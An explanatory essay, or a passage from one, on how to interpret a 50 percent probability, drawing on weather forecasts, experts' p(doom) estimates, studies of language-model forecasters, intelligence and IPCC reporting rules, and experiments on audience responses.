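Same-day forecasts had no gap at 50, which was more common than 40 or 60. The gap was widest for forecasts seven to nine days ahead, which come from computer systems that the company's meteorologists seldom override. The 50s also don't seem to have been replaced by coin flip, since that would have moved about as many to 40 as to 60, and eight days ahead there were more than three times as many 60s as 40s.

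Bickel and colleagues confirmed the gap in their larger study and explained it. The Weather Channel deliberately avoided 50 because it believed users would think the forecasters didn't know. Yet it rained in only about 22 percent of the daytime periods it forecast. Someone with no information about a particular day should therefore say 22, and a forecast of 50 means that rain is more than twice as likely as usual. Going from 22 to 50 percent raises the odds of rain from about 0.28:1 to 1:1, which requires evidence that is 3.5 times as likely to appear before a wet day as before a dry one.

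The National Weather Service, the government's forecaster, had no such gap. Above 20 percent, its forecasts became less common as the stated chance rose. It also outperformed The Weather Channel in most comparisons, though differences in forecast timing gave the Weather Service a slight advantage in some regions.

Avoiding 50 makes an otherwise good forecast only slightly worse. If the chance of rain really is 50 percent, a company that says 40 or 60 worsens its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.26. The Weather Channel's nine-day forecasts had a bigger problem, because rain followed between 12 and 32 percent of the time whatever the forecast. Even if rain followed forecasts of 60 percent as much as 32 percent of the time, saying 60 added about 0.078 to the expected score. Saying 50 would also have been a bad forecast, but it would have added only about 0.032.

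A lack of 50s therefore doesn't prove that forecasters have made careful estimates. Some of The Weather Channel's 40 and 60 percent forecasts would have been 50s under a different policy, and users could not tell which ones.

### Experts' 50s about AI risk

People who estimate the risk from advanced AI have no past AI disasters to count, so they lack the base rates that help economists and meteorologists. Many still state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. A p(doom) of 50 percent may come from a single line of reasoning, from several that conflict, from deferring to other people or from having no idea.

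A LessWrong user explains one such use of 50 percent in the post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?* The user can't construct a convincing scenario in which AI development continues and things work out, but there is much the user doesn't know or hasn't considered, "hence the 50% error margin." The user worries that listeners will think half of the futures the user imagines turn out well.

We can write this as a mixture of two possibilities. Let w be the user's trust in the imagined scenarios, which always end badly, and let q be the chance of a bad outcome if those scenarios have missed something important. Then

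p(doom) = w × 100 + (1 − w) × q.

If w is one half, the answer is 50 percent only if q is 0, meaning that everything the user overlooked would lead to a good outcome. With the same w and a q of 40 percent, the answer would be 70 percent. Alternatively, the user may trust the scenarios much less than the post suggests: if q is 40 percent, a p(doom) of 50 percent implies a w of only about 17 percent.

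The user compares this to a weather forecast of 100 percent that is right only half the time, and so really means 50. Correcting a weather forecast this way is sensible because we can count how often similar forecasts were right. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, so lowering 100 to 50 is also a guess.

A commenter suggested that the user was describing Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's term for uncertainty that we can't measure as a probability. The user agreed. But then 50 is an odd number to choose, because if w is one half and q could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, p(doom) could be anything from 50 to 100 percent, and 50 is the lowest value in that range. The user had a firm opinion about the scenarios and complete uncertainty about everything else, so neither "the chances are even" nor "I don't know" accurately summarizes their answer.

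Other experts could reach 50 percent from very different beliefs. Someone might think one theory of AI development makes catastrophe 95 percent likely, another makes it 5 percent likely, and the two theories are equally plausible. Their 50 percent would be a considered estimate, but it would have little resilience.

Experts may also adjust their own estimates towards those of their colleagues. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning gives 50 percent, an equally well-informed colleague's gives 10, and the researcher reports the average, 30. A listener who then averages the 30 with the colleague's 10 gets 20 and has counted the colleague's opinion twice. The original 50 would have been more useful to the listener. Experts can help by giving both numbers, or at least by saying which one they are reporting.

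Surveys of experts rarely collect such explanations, and their answer scales can make 50 percent harder to interpret. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about whether AI systems will ever have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Participants rated their confidence in their forecasts on a scale where 0 percent meant no confidence and 50 percent meant "somewhat confident". Both groups averaged about 52 percent.

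Dreksler and colleagues also asked how likely it is that we could tell if an AI system had such experiences. This time 50 was an ordinary probability. The AI researchers' average was 55 percent, and Dreksler and colleagues interpret an average so close to 50 as a sign that the group was unsure. But an average near 50 can also come from people who disagree. If half of a group said 25 and the other half said 85, the average would be 55 and the standard deviation 30, close to the actual standard deviation of 31. Many of the researchers must have given answers far from 50, so the average is weak evidence of how sure each of them was.

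## Fifty percent answers from language models

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 23 yes-or-no questions in a Metaculus tournament. Its average Brier score was 0.20, against 0.07 for the human crowd (lower is better). In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4's score and the 0.25 it would have received by answering 50 percent every time.

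Models have since come close to the best human forecasters. ForecastBench compares the two on future events and adjusts scores for question difficulty; lower scores are better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave GPT-4.5, then the best model, a score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. In an early 2026 Metaculus tournament, a team of leading bots finished 1.25 points behind a team of top human forecasters over 99 questions, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

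Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price with the question. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had clearly beaten that price. A model that answers 50 percent by copying the market price has neither made an estimate nor guessed, so its answer reflects only the traders' views.

Most of the 14 models in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) scored around 0.25 or worse without access to news. A model that answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25, but a mixture of confident right and wrong answers can give the same average. GPT-4's scores in 2023 varied a good deal from question to question, so it wasn't answering 50 percent every time.

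In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a forecasting system in August 2025 on prediction markets that were still open, 64 of which closed within days. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.100 when it could search for news and 0.361 when it couldn't. If it had answered 50% whenever it lacked information, it would have scored 0.25. Without search, it must have given many confident wrong answers instead of defaulting to 50%.

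### Where a model's number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word, a number or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Even when a model writes several paragraphs of reasoning before "Probability: 50%", the software picks the 50 the same way. The model might have had a 40 percent chance of writing 50, a 30 percent chance of writing 40 and a 30 percent chance of writing 60.

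Round numbers are common in the text that models learn from, which may make them likely tokens whatever the question. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer knowledge and maths questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its ratings. The models still favoured round numbers on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. But the most common ratings were 90, 95 and 100, not 50. The models were rating answers they had just chosen, so these results may not apply to forecasts of events.

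Training that rewards caution could also produce forecasts near 50 percent. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Alur and colleagues suspect that this makes models hedge toward 50, so that an event with a true chance of 85 percent might get a forecast of 60. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 estimated the chance that a corporate bond index would rise within a month. It put the share of past months in which the index had risen at about 61 percent, listed some risks and lowered its estimate from 62 to 60. The index rose, but 60 still looks like a considered estimate close to the base rate.

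Many systems also run a model several times and average the results. If five runs give 20 percent and five give 80, the system reports 50, although no run produced that number. Averaging ten runs improved Alur and colleagues' score on 498 ForecastBench questions from 0.1182 to 0.1140. But anyone who sees only the 50 can't tell whether the runs agreed.

### Looking for a pull toward 50

Schoenegger and Park checked whether GPT-4's forecasts clustered around 50% more than the crowd's did. GPT-4's forecasts were somewhat less spread out, but with 23 questions the difference was not statistically significant.

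Alur and colleagues instead tested whether moving forecasts away from 50 would improve them. They replaced each averaged forecast p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a = √3 ≈ 1.73.

Adjusting the averaged forecasts away from 50 percent turns 60 percent into 67 and 80 percent into 92. The adjustment improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, so the averaged forecasts had been too close to 50 percent.

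Whether cautious training was the cause is less clear. Superforecasters' combined forecasts also did best with an exponent of about 1.72, and nobody had trained the superforecasters on ratings of their answers. Combining forecasts may be enough to explain the pull toward 50 percent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar correction on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, without averaging several runs, and the correction made the Brier score 1.7 percent worse. The model and questions were also different, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

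None of this evidence is about answers of exactly 50, which the formula leaves unchanged. No study has isolated language models' 50 percent forecasts to test whether they are considered estimates or default guesses.

### Asking the same question many times

Unlike a person, a language model can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that repeated answers varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale and least when it was near 0 or 100. People show the same pattern.

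Zhu and Griffiths compare this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. In this theory, a person imagines n cases, counts the k cases in which the event happens, and answers

(k + β) / (n + 2β),

where β is a positive number that keeps small samples from producing extreme answers. The count k varies most from one attempt to the next when the event happens in about half of the imagined cases. If the person imagines no cases at all, the answer is exactly 50 percent, much like a default 50.

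To test a model's answer of 50, we could ask the question 20 times and compare the spread of its answers with the spread for other questions whose answers average about 50. A wide spread, say from 20 to 80, would show that the single answer of 50 was partly luck. Agreement is weaker evidence, because even a baseless 50 should come back every time if the randomness in a model's answers is turned off, as it was for Dai and Wang's models. As with people, it also helps to check whether the answer changes when it should, for example when the deadline is later.

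### Stated numbers and token probabilities

A researcher with access to token probabilities can also ask a model to answer "yes" or "no" and calculate

P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

If a model assigns a probability of 0.63 to "yes" and 0.27 to "no", with other tokens sharing the rest, "yes" has 70 percent of the combined probability of the two answers. If the same model states 50 percent in words, its stated number leaves out information that its token probabilities contain.

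Language models' verbalized confidence often disagrees with their probabilistic confidence. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found a fairly low correlation between the two. For one model, they rose together on one set of questions but were almost unrelated on another.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed the small model Llama-3.1-8B a record of 64 coin tosses. Raising the share of heads in the record from 25 to 75 percent raised the model's probability of heads as the next token by about 37 percentage points. But its answer to how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads rose by only about one. Larger models' stated answers followed the record more closely.

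Li and colleagues also tested resilience. They gave nine models either the full record of 64 tosses or just the counts, added 16 new tosses, and calculated how many tosses' worth of weight each model appeared to give the earlier evidence. The weight should have been 64 in both cases, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for the full record and from 9 to 151 for the counts. A model that starts at 50 percent and is then given 12 heads in 16 new tosses would move to 66 percent if it weighted the earlier evidence as 9 tosses, but only to 52 percent if it weighted it as 151.

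So a model's 50 can look firm or fragile depending only on how the prompt presents the evidence. This effect largely disappeared when three of the models reasoned before answering. They wrote out the counts, and the earlier evidence then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were also close to 64.

### Logical consistency

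Researchers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other before the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent would pass seven of them. The table shows two checks that this forecaster would pass and two that it would fail.

| Rule | With 50 percent for everything | Result |
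|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Passes |
| P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | Passes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.5 ≠ 0.5 + 0.5 | Fails |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) | 0.5 ≠ 0.5 × 0.5 | Fails |

We applied the second rule earlier, to the engineer's forecast and the safety inspection. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, some checks on conditional probabilities correlated above 0.9 with forecasting accuracy, while others predicted it poorly.

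Splitting the possibilities more finely can also reveal a partial pull toward 50. Suppose a model's answers are 70 percent its own estimate and 30 percent a default of 50. Its answers for an event and its negation will still add up to 100 percent. But for four outcomes, only one of which can happen, they will add up to

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130 percent.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether their GPT-5.1 forecaster's probabilities added up to 100 percent. The forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For an event and its negation, the average squared error in the total was 0.047, which corresponds to totals about 22 points away from 100 percent. For splits into three or more outcomes, it was 0.224, or about 47 points. A pull toward 50 would produce this kind of difference, but squared errors don't show whether the totals were too high or too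 low.

The researchers then trained a smaller model to revise related forecasts together, using the reasoning behind each one. This cut the error on the finer splits to 0.022 and improved the Brier score to 0.138. When they left out the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3 percent to 2.7 percent, so the reasoning evidently contained useful information that the numbers did not.

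### Training to forecast and permission to abstain

Training a model on the outcomes of past questions can push its answers to the extremes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), 39.3 percent of one such model's forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. Many were exactly 0 or 100, including some on questions that the model's output had described as uncertain. Safeguards during training reduced the problem. A model with this problem may rarely answer 50 but still be no better at identifying events that are about as likely as not.

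Competition can also discourage 50s. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a coin biased two to one, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. Before the first toss, 50 percent is the right forecast for every toss and has the best expected score. But in a long contest, a rival who always forecasts 67 percent heads will usually win if the coin favours heads, and one who always forecasts 33 percent will usually win if it favours tails. Over 100 tosses, the forecaster who says 50 beats both rivals only about 4 percent of the time. Developers who keep whichever model tops a leaderboard may therefore be selecting against honest 50s.

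Prompt instructions may also prevent some default answers of 50%. *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains forecasting models, uses a prompt that rules out "uncertain" as an answer and warns against "a reflexive uniform split" on multiple-choice questions. But a model with no relevant information still has to give a number.

Allowing models to abstain might separate considered estimates of 50 percent from default guesses. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing over expressing uncertainty. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, guessing can only raise the score. But no study has let models decline to forecast events and measured how often they still answered 50. Researchers could offer "no estimate" as an option in a random half of runs on the same questions. If most of the 50s disappeared when models could abstain, they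 were probably defaults.

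## How to report a probability and how little lies behind it

Readers can't tell whether 50 percent is a considered estimate or a default guess unless the forecaster reports more than the number. Intelligence agencies and scientific panels have written rules about what else to report, because officials act on their probabilities and often can't question the people who produced them.

### Official rules for the middle of the scale

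*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), issued in 2015 by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives intelligence analysts seven levels of probability, each with its own phrases. "Roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a much wider band of 33 to 66 percent for "about as likely as not" (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*).

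| Credence | US intelligence phrase | IPCC phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | unlikely | unlikely |
| 40% | unlikely | about as likely as not |
| 50% | roughly even chance | about as likely as not |
| 60% | likely | about as likely as not |
| 70% | likely | likely |

The IPCC also allows "more likely than not" for anything above 50 percent, so a climate scientist at 60 has a choice of phrases.

Neither band shows how firm a credence is, so US analysts also report their confidence, which depends on the quantity and quality of their sources and their understanding of the topic. They are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. ODNI also asks analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, which developments would change it.

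These rules are hard to apply. The National Intelligence University (2024) reports that agencies have struggled with the confidence levels because ICD 203 never defined them, and asks whether analysts should use them. One practitioner wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the ICD 203 framework.

The IPCC bars authors from using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Authors who know too little to give a probability must describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between sources as low, medium or high. Authors who do give a probability may leave out their level of confidence in it only if that confidence is high or very high. So if authors follow the rules, "about as likely as not" without a stated confidence level is a considered judgment.

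An earlier version of the guidance, IPCC (2005), already included the ban. It also warned authors against overusing the middle category for evidence or agreement as a "safe" option that gives readers little information. But it defined "medium confidence" as about a 5 out of 10 chance of being correct, which gave authors another way to report 50 percent. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed those numbers and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

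*Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three later IPCC special reports, notes that the panel had not updated the framework since 2010. Critics had complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. So a reader can't be sure that every "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report follows the rule.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lets its experts express uncertainty as a single value, a range or a full distribution. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, ask experts to quantify as much of their uncertainty as possible and describe the rest in words.

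Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2021), in *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards*, used ranges of probability to judge whether certain treatments make animal by-products safe enough for fertiliser. Eight experts considered 52 combinations of material, treatment and organism. Each expert gave a range, and the group discussed these and agreed on one. For pig bristles heated to 100°C, the group gave a 33 to 66 percent chance that five minutes would reliably destroy enough of the hardiest viruses, and a 50 to 95 percent chance that an hour would.

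Suppose a regulator will approve a treatment only if it is at least 90 percent likely to work. The whole range for five minutes is below 90 percent, so the regulator can reject that treatment without a more precise estimate. The range for an hour includes 90 percent, so further tests could change the decision. Experts who knew nothing could give a range of 0 to 100 percent, which nobody would mistake for a considered estimate of 50 percent.

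### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that estimates ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance at 60 percent and some other analysts put it at 40 percent. A week after the raid that killed bin Laden, President Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" on television. In other accounts, he concluded the chances were 50-50.

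The simple average of 40, 60 and 95 is 65. To get 50, the president would have had to give most of the weight to the lowest number. Even if the 95 got only a tenth of the weight, the 40 would need about two thirds. Friedman makes this objection in a longer excerpt from the interview, published by WUSF (2014), and considers the lowest estimates the least credible. He would have given the president a weighted average of the estimates and a separate statement of how much confidence people had in it.

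Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that an analyst can always condense a range of probabilities into a single number that is clearer and logically no different. Defenders of imprecise probabilities would disagree, but a president who must act or not act today still has to judge whether the chance is high enough. If Obama had wanted at least a 60 percent chance that bin Laden was in the compound before risking the raid, an estimate of 65 would have justified it and an estimate of 50 would not. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show which estimate was best, since events with a 40 percent chance happen fairly often.

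A summary of 50-50 also leaves out whether waiting would help. If another month of surveillance could raise the estimate to 90 percent or lower it to 10, the case for waiting would be strong, although bin Laden might leave in the meantime. If surveillance had already revealed all it could, waiting would only add risk. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore think statements of confidence are most useful when they indicate how far new information might move the estimate.

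John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* argues that Obama's 50-50 was not a probability. It quotes Obama's later complaint that the discussion had produced "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". On this reading, Obama meant that nobody knew. His television interview fits either view, because after saying "55-45" he added that they couldn't say definitively that bin Laden was there. Friedman's criticism is strongest if 50-50 was Obama's estimate. If Obama meant that nobody knew, he may not have weighted the analysts' numbers at all.

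### One forecast in several forms

The engineer from the earlier example, whose 50 percent forecast for the bridge depended on a safety inspection in May, could report that forecast in several ways.

| Form | What the engineer writes |
|---|---|
| Number alone | The chance of opening by the end of June is 50 percent. |
| Range | The chance is 50 percent, but could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent after the inspection. |
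| Confidence label | There is a roughly even chance of opening by the end of June. We have low confidence in this estimate. |
| Resilience | The chance is 50 percent. The May inspection will raise it to 70 or lower it to 20, and a pass is 60 percent likely. |
| No estimate | I have no estimate of when this bridge will open. |

Suppose a bus company must decide whether to sign a contract for a route across the bridge. The contract will earn $100,000 if the bridge opens by the end of June and lose $80,000 if it doesn't. Signing makes money on average if the chance of opening is above 80/180, or about 44 percent.

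The company can calculate from the number alone that signing is worth $10,000 on average. If it has to decide today and cares only about the average result, a vague 50 and a firm 50 should lead to the same choice.

The company can see from the range that its decision could change, because 44 percent lies between 20 and 70. But readers may misuse a range without a central estimate by taking its midpoint as the estimate. Here the midpoint is 45, which would reduce the apparent value of signing from $10,000 to $1,000. The engineer also has to explain what the range means, because it could describe possible results of an inspection, disagreement among colleagues or one person's doubts about their own reasoning. The company can expect an answer in May only if the range describes inspection results.

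A company that reads "low confidence" knows to be careful but has no number to calculate with. Readers may also take the phrase to mean that the event is less likely. In their study of the Good Judgment Project, Friedman and colleagues point out that most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads with high confidence, yet official reports often blur probability and confidence. They describe a 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, in which the CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought this was less likely or just thought the evidence was weaker.

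The resilience statement is the most useful form if the company can wait. After a pass, signing is worth

0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $80,000 = $46,000.

After a failure, signing would lose $44,000 on average, so the company would refuse. Since the bridge has a 60 percent chance of passing, waiting is worth 0.6 × $46,000, or $27,600. That is $17,600 more than signing now, so the company should wait if the delay costs less than that.

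If the inspection could only move the estimate to 52 or 47 percent, the company would sign after either result and gain nothing by waiting. Waiting helps only if new evidence could move the estimate across the 44 percent threshold.

In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis advised people who are very unsure to keep a precise number and state its resilience, meaning how far they would expect it to move with more thought or evidence, because a vaguer number loses information. Stating resilience takes more work than adding a label, but asking for it can also reveal that a 50% was a default guess.

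Resilience also matters when the company has a second opinion. Suppose a consultant puts the chance at 20 percent after studying 10 similar bridges. If the engineer's 50 percent also comes from 10 bridges, and they are different ones, the company can average the two numbers and get 35 percent, which is too low to sign. If the engineer studied 90 bridges, the weighted average is

(90 × 50 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 47 percent,

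and the company should sign.

If the engineer answers "no estimate", the company will look to other sources. If it finds that 30 percent of similar bridges open on time, signing would lose $26,000 on average. A default answer of 50 percent would have made the same contract look profitable, so the engineer helps the company more by admitting ignorance than by giving a number.

### How audiences respond

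Readers may not respond to these forms in line with the calculations. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in Britain a series of lottery tickets that each paid either 200 pence or nothing. They randomly assigned 51 people to see the chance of winning as a percentage and 149 to see it as an IPCC phrase. Participants then named the lowest price they would accept for each ticket, under a payment rule designed to reward honest answers.

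A ticket with a 50 percent chance of winning is worth 100 pence on average. People who read "50 percent" asked for 120 pence, while people who read "about as likely as not" asked for 109. Some of the second group might have thought the phrase meant less than 50 percent, so another comparison included only people who had interpreted it roughly as intended and who were similar in age and gender. The gap in that comparison was 14 pence, with a margin of error almost as large.

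Of the 149 people who read the phrase, at least 124 took it to mean between 40 and 50 percent, although answers ranged from 2 to 100. The IPCC's band is much wider, so if an author uses the phrase for a 35 percent chance, readers will probably think it means nearly 50.

The lower prices don't show that the phrase led to worse decisions. In both groups, the most common price was about 100 pence, and the people who read the phrase were closer to that value on average. They gave fewer very high prices and more very low ones, so a minority of participants may account for the gap. There is clearer reason for concern with the 75 percent tickets, where people who read "likely" asked for 23 pence less than people who read "75 percent", and their prices were further from the ticket's average value.

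Numerical ranges can also make people more cautious. Bodenberger and Thommes describe a 2009 experiment by Lex Borghans and colleagues in which people set lower prices for bets on urns as the range of possible probabilities widened, the behaviour Ellsberg described. Adding a range to a stated 50% could therefore lead some readers to turn down a good bet. But a 2018 study by Martin Kocher and colleagues suggests that the effect may apply only to moderate or high chances of a gain.

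Critics of numerical probabilities in intelligence work have the opposite worry, that a number makes a guess look scientific and encourages officials to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. In the first of two experiments, participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to aid local forces. Some saw probabilities as words and others as numbers. All participants then rated their support for acting, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

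Stating the odds in numbers rather than words generally made people more cautious. Among 199 officials who read about a hostage rescue with moderately favourable odds, numbers lowered average support for acting from 5.3 to 4.5 and raised average support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1, both differences of about half a standard deviation. But among the other 208 officials, who read all three scenarios, numbers lowered support for acting by only 0.1 points overall, which could easily be chance.

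In the least favourable version of the rescue scenario, the hostages had either an "even chance" or a "50 percent" chance of being at the suspected location. When the probabilities were given as numbers instead of words, support was 0.8 points lower among people recruited online and 0.4 points lower among officials, though the difference for officials could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of "50 percent", because each scenario gave all its probabilities in words or all of them in numbers.

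So words lowered the value of a lottery ticket but raised support for military action. This may be because people who already favour a plan can read a vague phrase optimistically. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. People pricing a lottery ticket have no plan to defend, so they may respond only to the vagueness.

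Acting on incomplete information is sometimes the right decision, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, so more caution isn't always better. The experiment is evidence against the fear that numbers encourage officials to rush. It did not test whether telling people that a 50 percent probability could soon become 70 or 20 percent makes them wait, as a resilience statement should.

Numbers did cause a problem when people had to give their own estimates. In the second experiment, participants used either percentages or seven phrases to judge the chances that 35 statements about foreign policy and national security were true. Those who used percentages were more overconfident, and the effect was greatest among those who were already the least accurate. Training may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training significantly improved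 performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

### Whether forecasters may say "I don't know"

If numbers make weak forecasters overconfident, one alternative is to let them decline to answer. A US Defense Intelligence Agency memorandum, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser reproduce, gives analysts a group of terms for this called "undetermined", which includes "do not know" and "unable to assess". But it lists no phrase for an even chance, so an analyst who has weighed the evidence and found it balanced would have trouble saying so.

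The main argument against this option is that people who say they don't know often know something useful. An analyst with no inside information about whether a foreign government will fall within a year may still know that most governments survive any given year, which is enough to rule out 50 percent. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser argue that analysts always have a coherent basis for putting a number on their beliefs, however subjective. Benford and colleagues agree that experts can give a probability for any well-defined question.

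People can also say "I don't know" to avoid blame. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the risk of being wrong, but skipping hard questions can improve a forecaster's score. Suppose someone averages a Brier score of 0.05 on ten easy questions and 0.20 on ten hard ones (lower is better), for an overall score of 0.125. Declining to answer the hard questions would improve their score to 0.05, even though their forecasts on those questions were better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

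A scorer can remove this advantage by treating every refusal as a 50 percent forecast. The same person would then score 0.15 after declining the hard questions, which is worse than if they had answered them. But this scoring again treats ignorance as even odds. It is usually fairer to replace a refusal with the base rate or the crowd's forecast, because a reader would probably use one of those instead.

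These arguments are stronger for professionals than for the public. An intelligence agency can give an analyst a week to find a base rate and can ask what the number is based on. A telephone respondent doesn't have that time and may just say 50 if "I don't know" isn't allowed. Even when "I don't know" is allowed, the interviewer can follow up by offering a range, as in the dementia survey.

An expert can also decline to give a probability and still share what they know. When IPCC authors can't tell whether something will increase or decrease, they must still explain which factors govern it and describe the conditions or evidence for each direction. Similarly, an engineer with no estimate for the bridge could name the inspection, explain what a failure would delay and point the bus company to the record of similar projects.
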